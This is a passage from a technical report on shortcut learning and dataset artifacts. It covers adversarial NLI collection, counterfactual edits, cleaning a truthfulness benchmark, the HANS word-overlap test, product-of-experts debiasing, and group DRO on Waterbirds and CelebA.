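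A filter can also leave cues behind, because it removes only the examples that its own model classifies easily. A cue that the linear classifiers cannot detect in the embeddings will survive, and a later model may learn it. When Le Bras and colleagues built the filter on an older and weaker model, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the remaining data. The filtered data contain many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so always guessing "neutral" would score above one third. The hypothesis-only score of 48.5% may therefore reflect this imbalance rather than leftover cues.

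Training on filtered data improved accuracy on some outside tests. With a milder filter that kept 182,000 pairs, accuracy on one group of items from HANS, the word-overlap test, rose from 28.2% to 46.3%, and it also rose on the other two groups. On seven other groups of test items, accuracy changed by less than three points. For photographs, filtering helped less than the loss of data hurt. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult images, a classifier scored 10.4% after training on the filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of it.

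### Asking people to fool a model

In adversarial collection, workers test their examples against a model as they write them. For Adversarial NLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each crowd worker a short passage and a label and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but a model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's prediction immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and repeated the process. They used BERT in round 1 and groups of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3.

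Workers found it harder to fool the models as the models improved. Confirmed errors made up 18.3% of the examples in round 1 and about 8% to 9% in the later rounds. The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples, including some that had not fooled the model, and 3,200 test examples, all of which had fooled it. The scores below are for models trained on the new training examples and three older datasets. Guessing would score 33%.

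| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Nie and colleagues describe the hypothesis-only scores as poor. The scores are far below the 71.4% that the same model reached on SNLI, but they are still 9 to 16 points above guessing, and in rounds 2 and 3 reading the passage added less than three points. A hypothesis-only model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33%, so the cues from those datasets no longer worked and the workers had introduced new ones. Nie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses, and suggest negation in contradictions as an example.

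The main objection is that the test measures the weaknesses of the model used to collect it. RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points in round 1, where BERT had been the opponent, but by less than one point in the rounds collected against RoBERTa. XLNet, which was never an opponent, trailed RoBERTa in round 1 and led it in the later rounds. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that annotators will converge on the kinds of reasoning hardest for their opponent. The resulting dataset can be useful for training, but its mix of problems reflects that opponent, and low scores on it are hard to compare across models.

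### Editing examples in pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs that differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers make such pairs by rewriting film reviews so that positive reviews became negative or the reverse, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For SNLI, workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and other workers checked the results. Workers received $10,778 in total for editing about 2,400 reviews and 2,500 sentence pairs.

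If an editor reverses a review's verdict but leaves in the word "horror", the word appears once with each label and no longer helps predict the label. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews had treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Adding the edited reviews to the training data broke both associations.

That classifier scored 85.1% on new original reviews after training on 3,400 originals, but only 54.3% on edited ones. When half of the training reviews were edited versions, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews. BERT improved less, from 86.1% to 95.1% on edited reviews. It also improved by about four to five points on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. These gains matter more than those on edited reviews, because the same pool of editors produced the edited reviews for both training and testing, and a classifier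 could have learned some of their habits. BERT could tell an edited review from an original one 77% of the time.

On SNLI, a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy dropped from 60.2% to 44.0% when edited pairs replaced most of its training data, so the edits did make the hypothesis alone less predictive of the label. But Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that models trained on the edited data did no better on other datasets than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI, and some were less robust to challenge examples. Breaking a correlation in the training data does not guarantee that a model learns the intended feature instead, and a few thousand edits cover only the changes that editors thought of.

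The dispute over "terrible" also applies to edited datasets. *CORE* (2022), which presents a way to automate such edits, reports word statistics for 1,700 original film reviews combined with 1,700 human-edited ones. "Terrible" still had a z-statistic of 15.4, and "great" had one of 19.4. Editors had left the genre words alone and replaced the words of praise and blame, as the instructions implied. The combined data are still full of artifacts by Gardner and colleagues' test, but on Eisenstein's account the edits should leave these words informative.

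Gardner and colleagues recommend that edits change the label only about half the time. They prove that this removes single-word artifacts from the edited examples, under independence assumptions that they call unrealistic. In a set of yes-or-no questions where edits changed the label at close to this rate, nearly all words passed the test for artifacts. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the edited texts showed about as many artifacts as the originals. However, this comparison treated the edited reviews separately from the originals, so it did not measure how their artifacts cancel when a model trains on both versions.

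### Cleaning a truthfulness benchmark

TruthfulQA is a widely used benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones without seeing the questions. The classifier used six features: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and their variety. It was right 68.9% of the time.

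The main measure of the leak was the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC for TruthfulQA was 0.715, mostly because of negation. For HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and invented answers, it was 0.973, because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones average 2.3.

Their cleaning method, Audit-Prune, gives each question a score for how strongly its two answers reinforce the leak:

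$$b_i = \sum_{f\in F_i} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|$$

Here Δ is the difference in feature f between the correct and the incorrect answer, in standard deviations, and β is the weight the classifier gives to that feature. The sum covers only the features F whose difference has the same sign as in the whole dataset. The program removes the question with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any removed question that does not raise the AUC above that limit.

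The cleaned version keeps 476 questions and has an AUC of 0.528. Using AFLite to cut the benchmark to the same size left an AUC of 0.603, because AFLite removes questions that are easy for any reason, not just because of these six features. The cleaning changed the ranking of 14 openly available models little. The rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.915, toward the low end of what random subsets of 476 questions gave. The leak may therefore not have distorted comparisons among those models much, most of which are small and old by 2026 standards.

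Cleaning TruthfulQA made more difference to classifiers trained on it. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either the full benchmark or the cleaned version. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length that mark true answers in TruthfulQA. For eight of the models, training on the cleaned version gave better results on these pairs, five of them by a statistically significant margin. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing. On 131 naturally written pairs, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine models.

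Whether all 314 removed questions were faulty again depends on what counts as an artifact. As Namjoo and colleagues note, the correct reply to a misconception is often a denial, so an answer may contain "no" because the denial is true. The six features also miss other cues. Their paper cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which a language model trained on the answer choices alone reached 83% on this version of TruthfulQA, though some of that accuracy could come from knowing which statements are true. Cleaning did not entirely remove the six cues either. A classifier that used only those cues got all 131 reversed pairs wrong whether it was trained on the full benchmark or the cleaned one, probably because the weak correlation that remained was in the same direction.

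## The HANS test and training methods that resist word-overlap shortcuts

In NLI datasets, a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise is usually true, which gives a model another way to do well without working out what the sentences mean. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right by checking only that the premise contains "actor", "paid" and "judge". It would wrongly give the same answer if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect this shortcut.

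### Three rules that nearly always work on MultiNLI

HANS targets three rules of thumb, or heuristics. The table gives a pair for each in which the heuristic predicts entailment and is wrong.

| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
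| Subsequence | an unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete unit of its grammar, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic gets all three pairs wrong, since every hypothesis in the table uses only words from its premise.

Few training examples in MultiNLI contradict these heuristics. Among its 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and only 261 such pairs with another label. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these negation pairs with an extra rule and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else.

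The HANS pairs come from sentence templates filled in by a program, which made it possible to generate enough counterexamples. One template has the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", with the second noun and the verb as the hypothesis. It produces pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. Each template supplies 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The nouns and verbs combine into plausible sentences, and where a pair depends on how a particular verb works, that verb appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. HANS has only two labels, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "not entailed". Always answering "entailment" scores 50%.

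McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on both MultiNLI and HANS. The last three columns cover the HANS pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (receives a grammatical analysis) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
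| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the entailed pairs, all four models scored between 93% and 100%. BERT got few of the non-entailed pairs right, and its accuracy varied by type. It rejected about half of the clauses that followed words like "if" and "unless", but it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

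HANS is harder for people than MultiNLI, but people don't fail on it the way models do. Online workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and on the rest (77%), so the heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes. BERT also seems to have the necessary grammar. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They conclude that the examples in MultiNLI did not make clear how that knowledge applies to inference.

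### Adding counterexamples to the training data

If the data are at fault, adding the missing examples should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% in every category of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT could have memorised the templates, so they also trained it with some templates left out and tested it on those. Sometimes it learned something more general. Accuracy on pairs like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor" rose from 1% to 93%, although the added data contained no pairs of this type. In other cases BERT replaced one bad rule with another. When they left out the pairs that take their hypothesis from a clause after words like "unless" or "because", accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on the "unless"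 kind but fell from 100% to 3% on the "because" kind, where the hypothesis is entailed. For example, "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails that the banker ran. BERT had apparently learned to reject any hypothesis taken from such a clause.

McCoy and colleagues also tried another research group's sentences comparing two things, a construction absent from HANS. The added training raised accuracy on sentences that were not entailed from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones.

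Someone also has to think of the counterexamples. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used an automatic rewriter to alter MultiNLI pairs. Instructing it to increase word overlap did increase overlap, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites contradicted the word-overlap heuristic by having complete overlap without entailment.

### A hundred copies of BERT

A model's score on MultiNLI barely predicts its score on HANS, even among copies of the same model trained on the same data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

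| | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, not entailed: lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The copies' accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%. Yet two copies agreed, on average, on 93.1% of the MultiNLI development examples, so a developer who looked only at MultiNLI would have had little reason to prefer one copy over another.

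The 261 exceptions to the overlap heuristic make up 0.07% of the training pairs. If they are equally common in the development set of 9,815 pairs, it contains six or seven of them. Getting all of those wrong would lower a model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the 100 scores were spread over 1.2 points for other reasons. Development-set accuracy therefore cannot show which rule a model has learned, and neither can the training loss, to which these pairs contribute equally little.

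McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end in many different solutions with about the same loss, and that chance determines which one a model reaches. Later work fits this account. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), researchers grouped the same 100 models by whether one could be gradually changed into another without passing through much worse models. The two resulting groups almost exactly matched the models that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed.

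The spread also affects how to interpret any single HANS result, including BERT's 16% in the original study. If a new training method gains ten points in one run, the gain may come only from a favorable random seed.

### A near-human score on arguments

Mirroring a test so that its cues cancel can change scores even more. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

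BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77%, while people without training averaged 80%. This surprised Niven and Kao, because the task seems to need knowledge that nobody had given the model. They found that in 64% of items, the word "not" appeared in exactly one of the two warrants, and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

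They then added a second version of each test item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every word in the warrants now appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run dropped to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

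Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The mirrored test shows that BERT was choosing warrants without regard to the claim, but not how it chose them. In the original test set, the rule about "not" is right only 52% of the time where it applies, so other cues must have contributed. One could have been whether the warrant was believable, which is a different shortcut from counting a word. For example, it is true that other search engines don't redirect to Google. A model that always chose the more believable warrant might do well on the original items and would score exactly 50% on the mirrored set. Mirroring the training data as well did not settle the question, because BERT then scored above chance, which Niven and Kao attribute to word patterns that span claims and warrants.

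### Training with the shortcut already supplied

New counterexamples take work, and a model may learn only the kinds it sees. Three groups proposed in 2019 to leave the training data alone and change the loss instead: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*; He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*; and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. The best-known version is product-of-experts training. Clark and colleagues carry it out as follows:

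1. Train a simple "bias model" that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, it sees features such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, and whether the hypothesis is a run of words from it.
2. Freeze the bias model. For each training pair, multiply its probability for each label by the main model's probability for that label, and rescale the products so that they add up to one.
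3. Compute the loss from this combined prediction, but adjust only the main model.
4. After training, discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

With p for the main model's probabilities and b for the bias model's, the combined probability of label k is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

Training raises the main model's score for the correct label y in proportion to the gradient, whose size is $1-\hat p_y$ instead of the $1-p_y$ of ordinary training. If the bias model already gives the correct label a high probability, $\hat p_y$ is close to one and the gradient is close to zero.

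A simple bias model might have only one input, whether the premise contains every word in the hypothesis. In MultiNLI, 2,158 of the 2,419 pairs with complete overlap are labeled "entailed", so the model gives that label a probability of 89% for every such pair. For simplicity, this example combines the other two labels, neutral and contradiction, into one.

| Pair with complete overlap | Main model's probability for the correct label | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, product of experts |
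|---|---|---|---|
| entailed | 50% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| entailed | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| not entailed | 50% | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| not entailed | 90% | 0.10 | 0.47 |

At the start of training, the main model gives both labels equal probability. In ordinary training, the 2,158 entailed pairs then push it toward associating overlap with entailment with a total strength of 1,079, while the 261 exceptions push it the other way with a total strength of 131. In product-of-experts training, both totals are 233, so they cancel. Learning that overlap predicts entailment would not reduce the main model's loss, because the bias model already accounts for that pattern. If the bias model gives both labels equal probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues point out.

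In the worked example with a core feature c and a spurious feature s, the best prediction was 1.39c + 2.20s. Ideally, a bias model trained on s supplies the 2.20s term, and the main model can minimise the combined loss only by learning 1.39c. The main model used alone is then right 80% of the time, even if the spurious correlation reverses.

That result depends on the two features being independent given the label. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they are not by adding one token to each MultiNLI hypothesis that usually indicated the correct label, and a second that indicated whether the first was reliable. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to work against the bias model. It gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, when 33% would have been neutral. A variant that also learns how much weight to give the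 bias model on each example corrected this.

### Gains on HANS and their cost

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, report results on the two halves of HANS separately, for their own models and Clark and colleagues' model. The last column gives the average of the two.

| How BERT was trained | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
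| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| Product of experts, overlap features (Clark and colleagues) | 83.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| Product of experts, small bias model | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| The same, mixed with the ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |

The overall gain on HANS is five to six points, with a loss of one to three points on MultiNLI. Most of the improvement on the non-entailed pairs comes from answering "entailment" less often in general. Clark and colleagues' model gained 44 points on those pairs but lost 33 on the entailed ones. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) treats the non-entailed half as the key measure of robustness, but a model that never answered "entailment" would score 100% on it.

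Clark and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which did slightly better. They trained BERT with the ordinary loss but weighted each example by one minus the bias model's probability for the correct label. This raised the HANS score to 69.2% and left the MultiNLI score at 83.5%. They saw large differences between runs, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) lists seven published results for methods that target a known shortcut. Their HANS scores range from 66% to 72%, and the method with the highest HANS score has the lowest MultiNLI score.

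A model trained to avoid the shortcut will probably lose some accuracy on ordinary data, because the shortcut helps there. Clark and colleagues mention another cause: the main model learns little from examples the bias model gets right, so it effectively trains on less data. But accuracy on ordinary data does not always fall. For fact verification, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a bias model that saw only the claim, and the main model's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% on a test set with balanced claims and from 86.0% to 86.5% on ordinary data.

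These methods require a developer to know the shortcut in advance. Clark and colleagues chose overlap features that closely match the way McCoy and colleagues built HANS, which they could not have done without suspecting word overlap. Sanh and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by using a very small language model as the bias model and training it on complete premise-hypothesis pairs. With four million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, it learned mostly shallow cues, scoring 99.8% on the entailed half of HANS and 0.4% on the non-entailed half. Among 1,000 training pairs that the small model got wrong with high confidence, they found that 43% were predictions of contradiction for a hypothesis containing a negation, and another 43% were predictions of entailment for a pair with high overlap.

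The small model thus picked up two known artifacts that no one had specified, but removing its influence did not help equally with both. On MultiNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, BERT scored 77.0% after ordinary training and 76.5% after product-of-experts training. The method also needs examples on which the shortcut fails. When Sanh and colleagues added a hint about the label that was right in nearly every training example, accuracy fell with product-of-experts training as well as with ordinary training.

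A model that avoids a shortcut in its answers can still represent it internally. The title of *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) states the paper's main finding. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) cite it in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* as evidence that debiasing methods can reinforce shortcut features inside a model. They argue that these methods mostly change the final layer, which turns representations into labels.

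In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (April 2026) tried the idea on SNLI with a small model named ELECTRA. Accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The paper's equations give less weight to any example on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, rather than multiplying probabilities as the title suggests. This includes examples that the hypothesis-only model gets confidently wrong, which product-of-experts training emphasises.

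The drop in agreement is also weak evidence. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The higher figure cannot be right for the same model and test set, because models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be correct on at least 46.8% of the pairs, and they agree whenever both are correct. If the lower figure is right, even a perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model on 45.8% of the pairs, so there was little excess agreement to remove.

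### Larger and newer models

BERT still fails HANS with ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 10%, 1% and 5% on the three types of non-entailed examples. Product-of-experts training raised these scores to 54%, 15% and 29%, but the 54% score had a standard deviation of 19 points across three runs.

Larger models do better on HANS. Korakakis and colleagues trained eight models to compare ordinary training with their own method, InterpoLL. The table shows five of them. InterpoLL uses a small model to find the training examples that shortcuts get wrong, then blends their internal representations into those of easier examples with the same label. PAWS is a related test for programs that detect duplicate questions. Its pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

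| Model | HANS, ordinary | HANS, InterpoLL | PAWS, ordinary | PAWS, InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 61.2% | 67.8% | 44.9% | 54.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 70.8% | 77.4% | 47.5% | 59.6% |
| BERT-large | 73.8% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 59.4% |
| T5-large | 77.8% | 82.9% | 50.1% | 63.9% |
| T5-3B | 78.9% | 84.5% | 51.2% | 65.1% |

Larger models relied less on the shortcut here, but they still used it. T5-3B, which has three billion parameters, scored 78.9% on HANS. If it gets nearly all entailed pairs right, as BERT does, it is right on only about 58% of the non-entailed pairs. It has roughly four times as many parameters as T5-large and scored one point higher on each test. The low scores on PAWS suggest that a model can handle word overlap fairly well in one task and still be misled by it in another, although the models learned the two tasks from different datasets.

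HANS scores for the leading chat models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the results for T5 and GPT-2 are a poor guide to them. T5 and GPT-2 learned the task from MultiNLI, where overlap nearly always means entailment, but a chat model can do the task from an instruction without that training. A high score from a chat model would also be hard to interpret, because the HANS examples and templates have been public since 2019 and could be in its training data. It is therefore unclear whether scale has removed the word-overlap shortcut from current models or moved it to sentences that HANS does not cover.

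## Bird backgrounds and hospital marks in image classifiers

Image classifiers also rely on spurious features. Researchers can cut the object out of a photograph, paste it onto another background and see whether the classifier's answer changes. This helps show whether the classifier made a mistake because it never learned the core feature or because it learned the feature but gave it too little weight. The second fault should be much easier to fix.

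### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest or bamboo). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

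| Bird and background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |

The four counts come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which assigns them to the wrong groups. The order above corrects this using the 95% split and Sagawa and colleagues' count of 56 waterbirds on land.

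A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right and every image in the two small groups wrong. To detect this, Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each group and reported the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. In their test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough images of the rare combinations. They calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data.

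After further training, ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large photograph collection called ImageNet, classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was only 60.0%. A developer who saw only the average would hardly notice, because getting 40% of that group wrong lowers the average by about half a percentage point. A similar gap appeared on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

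### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. If $L_g$ is the average loss in group g and $n_g$ is the number of images in it, the average is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.012 in this sum. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest group loss instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

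Under this objective, doing better on landbirds in forests does not improve the objective while waterbirds in forests have a higher loss. The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales all the weights so that they add up to one, and scales each example's effect on the parameters by its group's weight. Training requires a group label for every image, but the finished model can classify new images without one.

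On CelebA, group DRO with the usual settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. A large network can fit every training image, and then all the group losses are close to zero and there is little left to improve under either objective. Group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a heavy penalty on large parameters and, separately, stopping after one pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy on Waterbirds.

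| Setting | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Heavy penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse on the rare groups, because a model that has to get some images wrong will tend to make its errors on the groups that contribute least to the average loss. The 6.7% after one pass suggests that the network learns the background before it learns much about the birds.

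Small groups remained harder to generalise from, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Used with the heavy penalty, the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

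Giving rare groups a larger fixed weight is simpler than group DRO and did nearly as well on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4% in the same comparison). But on MultiNLI, where groups were defined by the label and whether negation words were present, it scored 64.8% on the worst group, below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%).

Group DRO still helped when the groups were only approximately right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups using "wearing lipstick" instead of gender and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. A developer still has to suspect a feature close to the spurious one.

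### Why a larger model can do worse

Larger networks usually have higher average accuracy, but they can do worse on rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this can happen even when training weights make all groups count equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training images had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets. Without the weights, worst-group error was high at every size.

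Their explanation is that a small model cannot memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, so if the exceptions carry a large weight, it has to find a rule that covers them. A large model can follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, and training seems to favour whichever solution needs the least memorising. Suppose a model can read the background of a Waterbirds image perfectly but recognises the bird only 90% of the time. It would have to memorise 240 images if it relied on the background and about 480 if it relied on the bird, so relying on the background needs less memorising. Relying on the bird would need less only if the model could recognise it more than 95% of the time.

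In simulations with 3,000 artificial examples, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on the worst group when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with noise. They also proved that a large enough linear model gets at least two thirds of some group wrong when the spurious feature has very little noise and at most one example in 2,001 breaks the correlation.

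The explanation also predicts that discarding data can help. Keeping 56 images from each Waterbirds group leaves 224 images. A model that relies on the background then has to memorise 112 exceptions, while one that recognises 90% of the birds has to memorise about 22. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten points lower than the best small model trained on all the data, and its average error was about the same. Giving the rare groups extra weight does not help a large model in this way, because the weights multiply losses that are already close to zero.

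These results do not show that bigger models always rely more on shortcuts. On Waterbirds, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied model size only by changing the number of random combinations of features from a fixed network, so the part that processes the image stayed the same size. With strong regularisation, extra size seemed to help there. Larger language models also did better on HANS, the language counterpart of these tests, perhaps because they had learned more from general text during pretraining.

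### When the simple feature is the worse one

The memorisation argument assumes that the core feature is harder to read reliably than the spurious one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks can prefer a simple feature even when a more complex one predicts the label better, a tendency they call simplicity bias. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as well as possible. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, and six if positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands.

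In one artificial dataset, a simple feature was enough to classify 95% of examples correctly, and each of several seven-band features was enough to classify all of them. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% accuracy on new data, but the same kinds of network reached only about 95% when the simple feature was also available. Shuffling the simple feature among the examples lowered their accuracy to chance, while changing the banded features had no effect. Their accuracy on the training data was 98% to almost 100%, so they had probably memorised many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong.

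This goes beyond the worked example at the start of the report, where the classifier used the spurious feature because doing so lowered the average loss. Here a better rule was available, but training did not find it, even with many different settings of the training algorithm.

Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and replacing the vehicle at random did not change their accuracy. One of these networks scored 95.4% when it had to classify the vehicles alone.

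Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. It is hard to count the pieces of the decision boundary that separates gulls from sparrows in photographs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also says it is unclear what makes a feature of natural images easy or difficult to learn.

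### Retraining only the last layer

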